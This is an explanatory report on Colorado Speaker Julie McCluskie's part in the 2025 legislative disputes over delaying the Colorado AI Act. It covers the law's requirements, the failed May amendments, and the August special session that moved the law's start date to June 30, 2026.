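# Colorado Speaker Julie McCluskie and the 2025 fights over delaying the Colorado AI Act

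## The Colorado AI Act and the powers of the House speaker

Julie McCluskie, a Democrat from the mountain town of Dillon, became speaker of the Colorado House of Representatives in January 2023. Voters first elected her to the House in 2018, and she had most recently chaired the Joint Budget Committee, which writes the state budget, when her Democratic colleagues chose her as speaker, The Colorado Sun (2022) reported. She ran unopposed for re-election as speaker two years later. She is the first woman speaker from the Western Slope, the area west of the Continental Divide, according to the Summit Daily News' *Dillon's Julie McCluskie re-elected as Colorado's House Speaker*.

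In 2025, the Democrats who controlled both chambers of the Colorado legislature disagreed over whether to delay or rewrite a law they had passed the year before, or let it start on time. The law, SB 24-205, known as the Colorado AI Act, regulates AI systems used in important decisions about people and was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. An attempt to change it failed in May, legislators moved the start date to June 30, 2026 in an August special session, and they repealed the law in 2026. Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, the law's main author, led the negotiations, and most of the news coverage focuses on him. This report examines Speaker Julie McCluskie's part in the dispute, starting with what the law required and what a Colorado speaker can do.

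### What the law required

The act covers any AI system that makes a consequential decision or is a "substantial factor" in one. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defines a consequential decision as one that materially affects whether a Colorado resident gets a job, schooling, a loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal help or an essential government service, or on what terms. An AI output is a substantial factor if it assists in the decision and could change the result. A system can still be covered even if a person signs off on the final decision.

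The act aims to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment or impact that results from the use of an AI system and disfavors people because of age, race, disability, sex or another protected trait. It calls those who build or substantially change an AI system developers, and those who use one to make decisions deployers. Both had to take "reasonable care" to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of such discrimination.

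Because reasonable care is a vague standard, the act presumed that a company had met it if the company carried out a list of specific duties, though the attorney general could rebut that presumption in court. Developers had to summarize the training data for their customers, disclose the system's known limits and explain how they had tested it for discrimination. Deployers had to run a risk management program and complete an impact assessment, a written analysis of the system's purpose, data and discrimination risks, at least once a year and after any substantial modification.

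For example, a retailer with 600 employees might license a tool to score résumés and have its recruiters read only the highest-scoring applications. A woman applies, the tool gives her a low score, and the retailer rejects her without anyone reading her application. Under the act, the software company was the developer and the retailer was the deployer. Before the decision, the retailer had to tell her that an AI system would be a substantial factor in it, what the system was for and how to contact the retailer. After rejecting her, it had to give her the main reasons, how much the score contributed, and the type and source of the data behind the score. If the tool had misread her employment dates, she could correct them. She could also appeal, and a person had to review the appeal if that was technically feasible.

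If the retailer then found that the tool had been unlawfully marking down older applicants, it would have 90 days to notify the attorney general. If the software company received a credible report of the problem, it would have 90 days from then to warn the attorney general and every other customer it knew to be using the tool.

The applicant could not sue under the act, though she kept her rights under existing discrimination law. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation, as The Colorado Sun (2025) reported. Companies had a defense if they found and fixed a violation through their own testing or review while following a recognized risk framework. A retailer with fewer than 50 employees could skip the risk program and the impact assessment if it did not train the tool on its own data and met a few other conditions. It still had to give the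 applicant the notice, the reasons and the appeal.

### Why everyone expected changes

SB 24-205 reached the House on May 3, 2024, five days before the session ended. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it on May 17 and sent lawmakers a letter about his reservations, The Colorado Sun (2024) reported. He wanted industry and others to use the time before the law's start date to "fine tune the provisions," according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). He encouraged the sponsors to "significantly improve on this before it takes effect," The Hill reported.

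Within a month Polis had gone much further. About 200 technology executives and investors had complained to the state, and on June 13 he answered with an open letter that Attorney General Phil Weiser and Rodriguez, the bill's author, also signed. Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez (2024) promised to narrow the definition of covered systems, to put the burden on developers rather than on small companies using other firms' software, and to replace advance disclosure with investigation after the fact. They also proposed to treat the consumer's right of appeal as a right to complain to the attorney general. That would have been a large change for the rejected applicant, since the statute as signed let her appeal to the retailer itself. The three also said they were open to delaying the law, then more than a year and a half from taking effect, so that it could be brought into line with rules elsewhere.

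Neither McCluskie nor any other House leader signed the letter. It describes the revision as proceeding at the direction of the governor and "legislative leadership," which could include a House speaker. The letter is evidence of what Rodriguez had agreed to, but not of McCluskie's view.

Weiser later attributed some of the trouble to the bill's quick passage in 2024, telling senators that it had needed more time for feedback (*Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, 2025). A task force was supposed to supply some of that feedback. The legislature had created it through a companion bill, HB 24-1468, to advise the Joint Technology Committee on changes, and its members included business, labor and consumer groups. Its recommendations led to a 2025 bill, SB 318, which failed that May, as Andrews (2025) recounts in *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative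 session*.

### McCluskie's record on the 2024 bill

McCluskie did not sponsor SB 24-205. Its House sponsors were Brianna Titone, Manny Rutinel and Monica Duran, who was the House's Democratic majority leader.

McCluskie's votes are only partly clear. She was among the 51 members who backed the last House floor amendment on May 8, 2024, according to FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The House then passed the bill 41–22. LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2024) gives that vote by party, not by name, with 39 Democrats in favor, six against and one absent. Most Democrats voted yes, but neither that nor her support for the amendment establishes how she voted on the bill. She voted for the companion bill that set up the task force, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence & Biometric Technologies* (2024).

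McCluskie also signed SB 24-205 on May 13. Her signature doesn't show what she thought of it, because the speaker and the Senate president sign bills that have passed before the bills go to the governor.

### What each side wanted

Technology companies and investors first opposed the bill, then sought to narrow and delay the law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Polis to veto the bill on May 7, the day before the House passed it. Three days later, Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology industry association, objected to the disclosure requirements. After the signing, Dan Caruso, a Colorado investor who had founded the telecom company Zayo, told The Colorado Sun (2024) that the law would add to the burden on startups building AI in the state. He also warned that a grocery store could face new reporting duties because its cash registers used AI to add up purchases. The law's text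 gives that example little support, because totaling a grocery bill is not a consequential decision. At most, the store might have had to tell customers that they were dealing with an AI system.

Businesses were divided, though. Developers and deployers could not agree on who should be responsible for a system once a customer was using it, and David Stauss, a privacy lawyer, told Andrews this was part of the reason the 2025 bill failed. Loren Furman, head of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce and a member of the task force, supported a delay because her members had not settled on what they wanted instead.

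Schools and other public bodies had a stake in the act as users of AI. Its list of consequential decisions includes school enrollment and essential government services, so a public agency that sorted applications with an AI tool could face a deployer's duties. The concern was mostly money, and Polis pressed it. When he put the law on the agenda for August 2025, he cited the cost of implementation to government as well as to business, according to Axios' *Colorado debates AI law ahead of special session* (2025).

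Consumer groups and unions wanted the law to start on time with its main protections intact. The public interest coalition's *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*, whose signers included the Colorado AFL-CIO, the ACLU of Colorado and Consumer Reports, singled out the broad definition of covered systems and the direct notice to consumers as worth keeping. The June 2024 letter had proposed cutting back similar features. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, another signer, told The Colorado Sun that the proposed changes would "completely neuter the law," and complained that officials had announced them before the task force met. These groups did not think the 2024 act was strong even before the proposed changes. Consumer Reports' *Colorado General Assembly passes artificial intelligence consumer protection bill* called it "a step in the right direction" that would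 need aggressive enforcement.

### What a speaker controls

The speaker of the Colorado House refers bills to committees, presides over the chamber and leads the majority caucus with the majority leader. The choice of committee can decide whether a bill passes, since some committees are friendlier than others. SB 24-205 went to the committee on state, civic, military and veterans affairs, which sent it on by 7 votes to 4. But the speaker cannot block a bill by refusing to refer it, because the state constitution requires that every bill get a committee assignment and a vote on the merits, according to the Colorado Office of Legislative Legal Services' *Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Special Legislative Sessions*.

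McCluskie had no such powers in the Senate, where Rodriguez controlled the calendar as majority leader. She had no procedural way to advance an AI bill there if he did not want it to move.

The governor, not the speaker, decides what a special session is about. He calls the session by proclamation, and lawmakers may act only on the subjects it names. He cannot dictate the form of the legislation, and lawmakers may adjourn without passing anything. Each member judges whether a bill fits the governor's call when voting on it, and the governor and perhaps a court judge that later. The speaker does not rule on it, but she does help set the session's ground rules. The Executive Committee of the Legislative Council, made up of six legislative leaders, usually limits how many bills each member may introduce and sets the deadlines. Vote Smart lists McCluskie as the committee's vice chair.

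Six of McCluskie's fellow House Democrats voted against the AI bill in 2024, when the party held 46 of 65 seats, and her caucus could be hard to manage. The Summit Daily News' *Julie McCluskie has guided Colorado Democrats to policy wins* describes lawsuits and shouting matches among House members in her first two sessions as speaker, and two Democrats who resigned over the vitriol. A speaker can persuade, bargain and count votes in such a chamber, but much of that happens in private, which is one reason her part in a fight like this is hard to trace.

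### How a bill gets through the House

A bill must pass two floor votes in each chamber, called second and third reading, on different days. On second reading, the House sits as a committee of the whole, in which all members debate and amend the bill under looser rules. The committee then reports back to the House, which has to adopt the report. Members can try to amend the report first, which gives the losing side of a debate another chance, this time with a recorded vote. On May 7, 2024, one such amendment on the AI bill failed 21–43. The House took its final recorded vote, on third reading, the next day. Because the House had changed the Senate's text, the Senate had to accept the changes and pass the bill again, which it did within hours, on the last day of the session.

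Taking up a bill late in the session is risky because a regular session lasts 120 days, and bills not passed by then die. A bill that has not cleared second reading by midnight on the 119th day cannot get its third reading in time. Opponents who lack the votes to defeat a bill can therefore still block it by prolonging debate. Supporters can respond by calling the question, a motion to end debate and vote immediately, but the majority loses some goodwill when it cuts off its own members.

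A special session has no fixed length, but a bill's second and third readings in each chamber must still take place on separate days. Third reading in one chamber can take place on the same day as second reading in the other, so a bill needs at least three days to pass both.

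## The failed attempts to amend or delay the law in May 2025

Rodriguez and Titone introduced SB 318, their long-promised revision of the AI law, on April 28, 2025, according to the law blog Byte Back (2025). The session had to end by May 7, so the bill had nine days to pass both chambers. Business and consumer groups had already spent months negotiating changes to the law without reaching an agreement.

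### SB 318 and its critics

SB 318 would have eased the law for businesses by ending the duty of reasonable care and the requirements on impact assessments and reporting. It would also have delayed the law's start until 2027. Certain small businesses would have had until 2029, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law* (2025), a law firm's account of the bill's defeat. The bill also redefined algorithmic discrimination as a use of AI that results in a violation of existing local, state or federal anti-discrimination law, according to a summary by the Colorado General Assembly.

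Business groups still opposed the bill. When the Senate's business, labor and technology committee heard it on May 5, four witnesses for the Colorado Technology Association and one for the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce testified against it, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025). Two national technology groups, TechNet and the Information Technology Industry Council, wanted amendments, as did the Colorado Bankers Association. The Colorado AFL-CIO was neutral. McDermott Will & Emery describes testimony on both sides, but the official summary lists no witness in favor.

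The critics thought that "consequential decision" still covered too much, that companies could not technically do the required monitoring and disclosure, and that the notices to consumers were too intrusive. Industry leaders also wanted a narrower appeals process, so that companies would not have to respond in depth to every complaint, and more than the seven days SB 318 allowed for fixing a problem alleged by a consumer, according to The Sum & Substance's *Late-night legislative drama attempts to extend deadline for implementation of artificial-intelligence regulations* (2025). The Colorado Chamber of Commerce publishes that site, which covers industry's objections more fully than those of consumer groups.

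The consumer side's reasons are less clear. PYMNTS's *Colorado Officials Seek Delay in AI Regulations Start Date* (2025) mentions complaints from consumer groups and businesses but does not list them. The AFL-CIO had signed the coalition letter defending the 2024 law's protections, and SB 318 would have dropped the law's central duty. That is probably why the union federation would not support the bill.

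Rodriguez told the committee that he had introduced the bill although the groups had not reached agreement. At 12:15 p.m., less than an hour after presenting it, he moved to postpone it indefinitely, which kills a bill in Colorado. The committee agreed, 5–2. SB 318 never reached the House, so McCluskie neither referred it to a committee nor voted on it.

His timing mattered as much as the vote. Monday was the last day a new bill could start and still pass by Wednesday, according to *Colorado House Fails in Late-Night Move to Slow AI Rules* (2025), a Denver Post report reprinted by Government Technology. Business groups had helped defeat a bill that would have delayed the law to 2027, and there was no time left to write another. Titone complained afterward that AI industry leaders panicked and started calling legislators only at that point.

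### The letter of May 5

Late that afternoon, six Democrats wrote to the legislature asking it to delay the law until January 2027. The signers were Polis, Weiser, Denver Mayor Mike Johnston, U.S. Senator Michael Bennet, and U.S. Representatives Joe Neguse and Brittany Pettersen. Bennet and Weiser were rivals for governor in 2026.

The six argued that "more time is needed" to make the law "effective and implementable" (quoted in The Denver Gazette, 2025). Rodriguez, who had joined Polis and Weiser in their open letter of June 2024, did not sign this letter.

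As a legislator, McCluskie was one of the letter's recipients. She did not sign it, and neither PYMNTS nor The Sum & Substance reports a reply from her.

### Putting the delay into SB 322

It was too late to introduce a new bill, so supporters of a delay needed one already moving through the legislature. They chose SB 322, which dealt with the attorney general's duties in discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial. Senator Bridges had presented it to the same Senate committee on Monday, within a minute of Rodriguez's motion to kill SB 318, according to the times in the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-322* (2025).

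The Senate passed SB 322 by 35–0 on Tuesday, May 6, and the bill went to the House Finance Committee the same day. The speaker refers bills to committees, but SB 322 contained nothing about AI at that point, so the referral doesn't indicate McCluskie's view of a delay. At 4:28 p.m. the committee sent the bill to the floor by 11–2, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Vote Summary* (2025). Titone made the motion. Two other members who voted yes, Democrats William Lindstedt and Yara Zokaie, took opposite sides in the fight over the bill that night.

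Government Technology reported that IBM, Motorola and the Colorado Independent AI Coalition registered an interest in SB 322 in the hours before the debate. They may have heard about the plan. But the Colorado General Assembly's *Management of Consumer Protection Claims Critical Infrastructure* (2025) also describes an exemption from the state's right-to-repair law for some information technology equipment, which might equally explain IBM's and Motorola's interest.

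Reporters disagreed about who offered the amendment to delay the law. Colorado Politics' *Fix to 2024 AI bill causes tension, Democrat legislator sinks efforts* (2025) credits Shannon Bird, the House sponsor of SB 322. The amendment, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Floor Amendment* (2025), has Lindstedt's name at the top, and two other news reports also name him. Bird spoke in support of the amendment.

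The bill was about discovery, so Lindstedt's amendment first had to broaden its title to cover AI. It cut the end of the title, leaving only the attorney general's management of consumer protection claims. That covered the AI law, which the attorney general enforces as a consumer protection measure.

The amendment then changed February 1, 2026 to January 1, 2027 in nearly every section that imposed a duty on developers or deployers. The exception was the requirement that companies tell people they were interacting with an AI system, which would still have taken effect in February 2026. The amendment would have made this requirement somewhat stricter by also making companies disclose that the system was the principal basis for a consequential decision. News reports nonetheless described the amendment simply as a delay.

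### The debate on May 6

At about 10:20 p.m., Majority Leader Monica Duran got permission to limit debate on SB 322 to one hour. House leaders usually save such limits for highly partisan bills that Republicans are trying to filibuster. This time Democrats were threatening to filibuster, particularly Titone, who had sponsored the 2024 law with Duran.

Lindstedt introduced his amendment about ten minutes later. He told the House that school districts, businesses, colleges and the state's congressional delegation all wanted lawmakers to get the rules right, and that "we failed to do that this year." He argued that a delay would give them time to do it before people lost their jobs. Without one, he warned, lawmakers could have to return for a special session, which he didn't want.

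Titone replied that one delay would lead to another, and that large technology companies would keep operating without serious oversight in the meantime. Lawmakers could work through the summer and fall, she said, and have a bill ready for January, before the law took effect. She thought the February date would make everyone work harder. Companies had already had plenty of time to prepare, she said, and if they kept getting more, "they're going to try to repeal the law."

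Lindstedt and Titone disagreed mainly about how a deadline affects negotiations. Lindstedt thought it would force companies to comply with rules that nearly everyone expected to change, while Titone thought it was the only thing keeping industry negotiating. The evidence for her view from the previous year is mixed. The law had a fixed start date throughout, and negotiators still reached no agreement, but the date was far enough away that companies may not have felt much pressure until May.

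Lindstedt warned of a special session and Titone warned of a repeal, and both happened. The law's critics might have pushed for repeal even if the act had taken effect on time, so the repeal doesn't prove that Titone was right about the cause.

Titone was open to some delay. Eight days earlier she had sponsored SB 318, a larger rewrite of the law that would have postponed it until 2027. On the floor, she proposed an amendment moving the start to April 14, 2026, three months into the next regular session, but it failed. The amendment may have been a real compromise or just another stalling tactic, because by then she was trying to use up the remaining time.

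Zokaie had more success. She got the House to replace the bill's safety clause, which lets a law take effect as soon as the governor signs it, with a petition clause. Under a petition clause, opponents have 90 days after the legislature adjourns to gather signatures for a statewide vote on the measure. So even if the delay had passed, its opponents would have had another chance to stop it.

Debate ended after 11:30, and the House approved the amended bill on a voice vote, which leaves no record of who voted which way.

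### How the clock ran out

The House still had to adopt the report of the committee of the whole before midnight. Duran moved to call the question, which would have blocked amendments to the report. The House rejected the motion, 30–34. Democrats held 43 seats, so at least a dozen of them must have voted against their own majority leader.

Zokaie then moved to amend the report to show that SB 322 had lost, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Amendment to Report of the Committee of the Whole* (2025). Her motion failed, 18–46. It was the closest thing to a recorded vote on the delay that night, because the delay was by then part of the bill and a yes vote would have killed both. FastDemocracy's *Management of Consumer Protection Claims Critical Infrastructure* (2025) lists the votes by name. Seventeen Democrats and one Republican voted to kill the bill, while 26 Democrats and 20 Republicans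 voted to keep it.

Supporters of the delay seem to have had a comfortable majority, but they had run out of time. At least 16 of the 46 members who voted to keep SB 322 alive had not voted to cut off debate a few minutes earlier. If even a few of them had, the report would probably have passed before midnight. Republicans, who were in the minority, had reason to resist the motion to end debate, since the majority normally uses it against them.

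McCluskie voted no on Zokaie's motion, to keep the bill alive with the delay in it. That vote is the best evidence of her position from the regular session, but it isn't strong, because she may have had other reasons for it. She may have wanted to save the attorney general's provisions, which were still in SB 322 and had passed the Senate without a no vote. She may also have thought the House should not reverse a decision it had just made.

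Duran's procedural moves that night did not match her vote, so McCluskie's handling of procedure is no guide to what she thought of the delay. Duran limited debate and tried to force a quick decision, which would have helped the delay pass, but then voted for Zokaie's motion to kill the bill. The other two House sponsors of the 2024 law, Titone and Manny Rutinel, also voted for the motion.

A second amendment to the report failed 12–52 at 11:52 p.m., according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Floor Vote* (2025). McCluskie and Duran both voted no. FastDemocracy's roll calls cover these two amendments but not Duran's motion to call the question, so they do not show how McCluskie voted on that motion.

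Titone moved on to a third amendment and discussed it at a leisurely pace. At 11:59, Duran hurriedly interrupted her and asked the House to postpone the rest of its calendar until Wednesday. SB 322 died with its report unadopted, ending this attempt to delay the law.

### McCluskie's defense of the interruption

Reporters attribute the one-hour limit and the motion to end debate to Duran. The Sum & Substance refers more broadly to "House leaders," so McCluskie may have helped plan the night, but the first action Colorado Politics attributes to her came at 11:59, after she consulted the legislature's legal staff.

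On Wednesday, House Republicans lodged a protest over the lack of decorum and called Titone's treatment "a hostile eviction" that undermined the institution. They objected to how the leadership had treated a member who had the floor, and were not defending her position on AI. Of the 21 Republicans who voted on Zokaie's motion, 20 had opposed killing the bill that Titone was trying to block.

McCluskie answered that her "foremost priority is to protect and honor" the institution. She said the state constitution requires the House to print a journal for each calendar day, and day 119 was about to become day 120, the last of the session. If the House had adjourned even at 12:01 a.m., it would have adjourned *sine die*, meaning for good, with more than a dozen bills still awaiting final decisions.

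Much legislation was still at risk the next day, Wednesday. Lawmakers finished three dozen bills before adjourning at 7:22 p.m., and this last-minute work saved legislation on school funding and free school meals, according to Axios' *Colorado Democrats gut Uber and transgender bills ahead of adjournment* (2025).

McCluskie told members that the House's rules had gaps and ambiguities, that the situation was new, and that in other circumstances she would not have chosen to interrupt Titone. She had made the decision on staff advice in the last minute of the day. It was reasonable, given what would have happened if she had let the debate continue and the strict reading had turned out to be correct.

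The interruption also had little effect on what happened to the AI law. The House had already refused to stop the amendments, and the bill would also have died if Titone had spoken for another minute. In her reported remarks, McCluskie defended how the House had ended its day and took no position on whether lawmakers should delay the law.

The Republicans asked for their protest to appear in the House journal. McCluskie asked members to agree, although the protest was partly about her own decision, and they voted 63–1 to include it. Stephen Woodrow, a Denver Democrat, cast the only no vote.

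### After adjournment

Legislative leaders took questions from reporters after the session ended. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that Rodriguez still thought the talks were making progress. He said the difficulty had been finding a balance between business and consumers, and added, "I don't think that extending the date would've changed any of that." He planned to bring the groups together again within weeks.

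Republican leaders disagreed about what to do next. Lawmakers were already considering a special session because of possible federal Medicaid cuts, and Senate Minority Leader Paul Lundeen wanted the AI law on the agenda of any such session. House Minority Leader Rose Pugliese preferred to leave the work to a task force over the summer. The Colorado Sun quotes both leaders on the AI law but has no comment on it from McCluskie.

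## The August 2025 special session and the delay to June 30, 2026

On August 6, 2025, Governor Polis called a special session to address a state budget shortfall and put the AI law on the agenda. In July, President Trump had signed H.R. 1, a federal tax and spending law that cut corporate taxes. Colorado bases its income taxes on federal taxable income, so the state stood to lose about $1.2 billion in revenue that year. Polis's budget office projected a deficit of $783 million.

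### The governor's call and McCluskie's response

Polis's order, reprinted in Colorado's *Journal of the House of Representatives* (2025), set the session for August 21 and listed 11 subjects. Ten concerned taxes, spending, health care and food aid. The other was the AI law's "fiscal and implementation impacts" on businesses and on state and local governments.

Polis wrote that the law rightly aimed at bias in automated decisions but imposed high costs. State agencies alone would spend nearly $5 million a year to comply, and they would need extra money in the current budget because the law was due to start in February. He gave no figure for businesses or local governments. He complained that the changes promised in the June 2024 open letter had not happened. He asked lawmakers to make the law simpler and cheaper to follow, and to consider delaying it.

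Timing explains why Polis included the AI law better than the budget gap does. The next regular session would open in January, only weeks before the law took effect. The budget gap does not really explain the decision, because the $5 million was less than one percent of the deficit.

Rodriguez did not want to take up the law in August. He told The Colorado Sun (2025) that he had been ready to work on it all summer and bring a bill in January, and he warned that a short session would make a deal very difficult.

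McCluskie supported the special session, but her statement on the day it was called was about the federal budget law. In the Colorado House Democrats' *House Leadership and JBC Members* (2025), she said the law would take health insurance away from Coloradans and raise premiums by nearly 40 percent on the Western Slope, leaving lawmakers "no choice but to convene." She did not mention AI, and neither did Duran or the two budget committee members quoted alongside her, so the omission probably reflects the caucus's chosen message rather than McCluskie's own view.

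The bills she sponsored fit that message. She was a lead House sponsor of SB 1, which required the governor to bring plans for emergency spending cuts to the Joint Budget Committee, on which she had served. She also sponsored HB 1006, a bill to hold down health insurance premiums. She was not an original sponsor of any AI bill.

On August 18, three days before the session, McCluskie chaired an online meeting of House Democrats. According to the Colorado House Democrats' *House Democrats Caucus Meeting* (2025), the AI bills came first and took up 32 of the meeting's 78 minutes, more than all the other bills together. Sponsors spoke about two rival bills, one from Titone and Jennifer Bacon, the assistant majority leader, and the other from Lindstedt and Michael Carter, an Aurora Democrat. The minutes of the meeting are brief and record no opinion on AI from McCluskie. Her caucus had split over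 a delay in May, so she had good reason to let both sides speak, whichever bill she preferred.

### The competing bills

Members introduced four AI bills. The Colorado AFL-CIO and the ACLU of Colorado supported SB 4, from Rodriguez, Titone and Bacon. It would have replaced the law's requirements with disclosure duties and made developers and deployers jointly liable for discrimination. If a retailer used a résumé-scoring tool that unlawfully marked down older applicants, the software company that built the tool would have been liable for the harm along with the retailer. Under the 2024 law, each company was responsible only for its own duty of reasonable care.

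The change was meant to move some of the burden from deployers to developers, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). Schools, local governments and police departments stood to gain because they mostly buy AI tools rather than build them, while the companies that build the tools stood to lose.

HB 1008, from Lindstedt and Carter, was the industry's bill. Its backers included the Colorado Independent AI Coalition, the Denver shopping-app company Ibotta, and schools. Its Senate sponsors were Judy Amabile, a Democrat, and Lisa Frizell, a Republican. The bill would have regulated AI mainly through Colorado's existing civil rights and consumer protection laws, and most of it would have taken effect in 2027.

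The new rules in HB 1008 were light. As amended by a House committee on the first day, the bill would have required a chatbot that a reasonable consumer could mistake for a person to disclose that it was an AI system only if the consumer asked. The 2024 law generally required companies to disclose this even if the consumer didn't ask.

The other two bills came from Republicans, and Democrats killed both on the first day. Senator Baisley's SB 8 would have repealed the 2024 law's requirements and affirmed that existing consumer protections applied whatever technology a company used, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-008* (2025). A Senate committee voted 3–2 against advancing it. Representative Ron Weinberg's HB 1009 died in the House committee on business affairs and labor, which had approved HB 1008. McCluskie, who was responsible for referring both House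 bills as speaker, gave neither an obvious advantage by sending them to the same committee.

### Stalled in both chambers

SB 4 passed its first Senate committee on Thursday, August 21, and then stalled in the Appropriations Committee, where it was unclear whether Rodriguez had the votes.

The House sponsors of HB 1008 gave up on a rewrite the next day. The House Appropriations Committee struck the bill's text and replaced it with a delay of the 2024 law until October 1, 2026. The new version also postponed the requirement to tell people they were dealing with an AI system, which Lindstedt's May amendment had not delayed. Lindstedt said it was "quite difficult" to write AI policy in a special session and asked for more time to do it responsibly.

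He had argued much the same in May, and another regular session offered no guarantee of agreement.

On Saturday, Rodriguez removed Bridges, the Democratic senator who had carried SB 322 in May, from the Senate Appropriations Committee and added two progressives, Katie Wallace and Mike Weissman, who said they would vote to advance SB 4. The Democratic majority on the committee grew from 4–3 to 5–2. Rodriguez said he made the change because of the session's pace and the number of bills before the committee. The Colorado Sun reported that the AI bill was clearly the real motive and described such a mid-session change as highly unusual.

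The change in the committee's membership probably saved SB 4. The committee approved the bill 4–3 on Sunday, with Amabile, the committee's chair and a sponsor of HB 1008, the only Democrat opposed. Under the old membership, her vote and those of three Republicans would have defeated it.

McCluskie had also announced 14 one-day substitutions on four House committees on Thursday morning. In one of them, Alex Valdez replaced Sheila Lieder on the committee that heard HB 1008. This looks routine given the number of substitutions that morning, though Lieder later voted against delaying the law. The journal of the Colorado House of Representatives gives no reason for any of the substitutions.

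The House was ready to debate HB 1008 on Saturday afternoon, but Duran had the debate postponed until Sunday. Lawmakers could have finished the session as early as Saturday, but the AI talks were now keeping them in Denver.

### The framework of August 24

On Sunday, Rodriguez amended SB 4 to move the law's start from February to May 2026. He had opposed any delay because he feared it would only prolong the negotiations, but he told the Appropriations Committee that the state needed time to find out which of its agencies were using AI, and how.

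That night, "top Democrats" told their colleagues that they had the framework of a deal, The Colorado Sun reported. They released no details. Rodriguez would not discuss the framework and denied that there was a deal yet, but Representative Javier Mabrey and several lobbyists confirmed that a compromise was pending. Representatives of the largest technology companies said that negotiators had excluded them from the talks.

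The Colorado Sun did not name the top Democrats. McCluskie may have been among them, since she was the highest-ranking Democrat in the House, but the article identifies only Rodriguez as leading the negotiations. He said he was also talking with the governor's office and the technology industry. Neither The Colorado Sun's coverage nor the House Democrats' minutes and press releases record any contact between McCluskie and the governor's office, industry or consumer groups about the AI law. She may still have had such contact, since a speaker would normally talk to the governor during a special session and many of these conversations were private.

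Because of the pending deal, House Democrats who opposed HB 1008 let it pass second reading on Sunday night without debate. The bill would remain available as a fallback if the deal fell through.

The House then adopted the report of the committee of the whole on HB 1008, 44–18. McCluskie voted yes, as did every other Democrat who voted, including Titone and Zokaie, who had tried to stop a delay in May. Eighteen Republicans voted no, although most of their party had voted to keep the delay alive in May and would vote for one two days later. The vote is therefore weak evidence of what McCluskie or anyone else thought of an October start.

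### The collapse on Monday

The compromise started to fall apart on Monday morning, mainly over how liable developers and deployers should be when their technology led to discrimination. By the end of the afternoon, Rodriguez had given up on it. He amended SB 4 to drop the rewrite and delay the 2024 law until June 30, 2026.

Rodriguez blamed the largest technology companies. He told the Senate that business, consumer advocates, labor and educators had come together, but big tech objected because "they don't like the liability." Titone said "we had a good thing going" and that technology companies had wanted an unreasonable amount of influence over drafting the bill.

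Industry groups welcomed the delay. Brittany Morris Saunders, head of the Colorado Technology Association, said it would allow time for practical solutions that protected consumers, jobs and the state's competitiveness. Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce thanked Rodriguez for giving businesses more time "instead of pushing bad policy through a rushed special session process." Neither statement addressed the dispute over liability, and the coverage does not quote a large technology company explaining its objection.

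Everyone who described the collapse in detail agreed that liability was central to it, which is plausible because SB 4 placed the greatest demands on the companies that build AI systems. Rodriguez's claim that business had come together is harder to accept, because Furman, who represented businesses well beyond big tech, called the policy bad. Some Democrats also had doubts about passing a rewrite in a few days. Amabile had complained on Sunday about "every single little fiefdom of stakeholder groups" fighting with the others, and worried that lawmakers would pass something with unintended consequences.

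Technology lobbyists worked intensely throughout the session, and at times people shouted in the halls outside the two chambers. Senator Julie Gonzales, a Denver Democrat, voted for the delay but told her colleagues that all 35 senators had seen "the stunning brunt of AI leverage." She urged them to keep working to hold the companies accountable.

Titone took her name off SB 4 on Monday, leaving Bacon as its only lead sponsor in the House, and said she would not support "kicking the can down the road." *Colorado Special Session Adjourns After Six Days*, a summary from the credit union trade group GoWest Association, nonetheless describes the delay as a compromise that all sides grudgingly accepted.

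If lawmakers had passed nothing, the 2024 law would have taken effect in February, as Rodriguez had long wanted. As majority leader, he could probably have kept HB 1008 from passing the Senate. He chose a delay anyway and told senators it would let them build on their progress. His date was three months earlier than the one in HB 1008 and six months earlier than the one the House had debated in May.

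### The final votes

SB 4 already had the June 30 date when it reached the House on Monday. The House Appropriations Committee changed only the bill's title, removing a reference to an appropriation. The House approved the bill on second reading that night and adopted the report 40–20, with McCluskie voting yes. Duran had the final vote on HB 1008, which contained the October date, postponed until Tuesday. The House never took that vote, and the bill died.

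On Tuesday, August 26, Republican Ken DeGraaf asked three times for permission to amend SB 4 on third reading. McCluskie had announced on the first day that the House would allow such late amendments with members' permission, but members refused all three requests, and she voted no each time. A substantive change could have kept the House and Senate in session longer.

The House then passed SB 4 by 48–14. Thirty Democrats voted for it, three fewer than the 33 votes a bill needs in the 65-seat House, so the delay depended on Republicans. Twelve Democrats and two Republicans voted no. Of the 2024 law's three House sponsors, Titone and Manny Rutinel voted no and Duran voted yes. The Senate vote was 29–3, The Colorado Sun reported, and all three no votes came from Democrats.

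The Democratic opponents argued that lawmakers were rewarding companies for refusing to compromise. Titone told the House that big technology companies would not accept any liability and "don't want to be responsible." Lieder asked whether people were really free when private companies had so much power over who got jobs, health care and loans. Others complained that the legislature was letting the technology lobby bully it.

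Their complaint was stronger than it had been in May, because industry had now rejected or failed to support two attempted rewrites and had won more time after months of negotiations. But the alternative in August was to let the 2024 law take effect, and even Rodriguez and Titone had been trying to replace much of it.

McCluskie voted for SB 4 and then signed on as a co-sponsor. By the time she voted, the bill did nothing except delay the AI law, so her vote is much better evidence of her position on a delay than her May vote to keep SB 322 alive. She clearly accepted a delay once the talks had failed. She may still have preferred the rewrite that Rodriguez had been negotiating, since he voted for the delay even though he had sought the rewrite.

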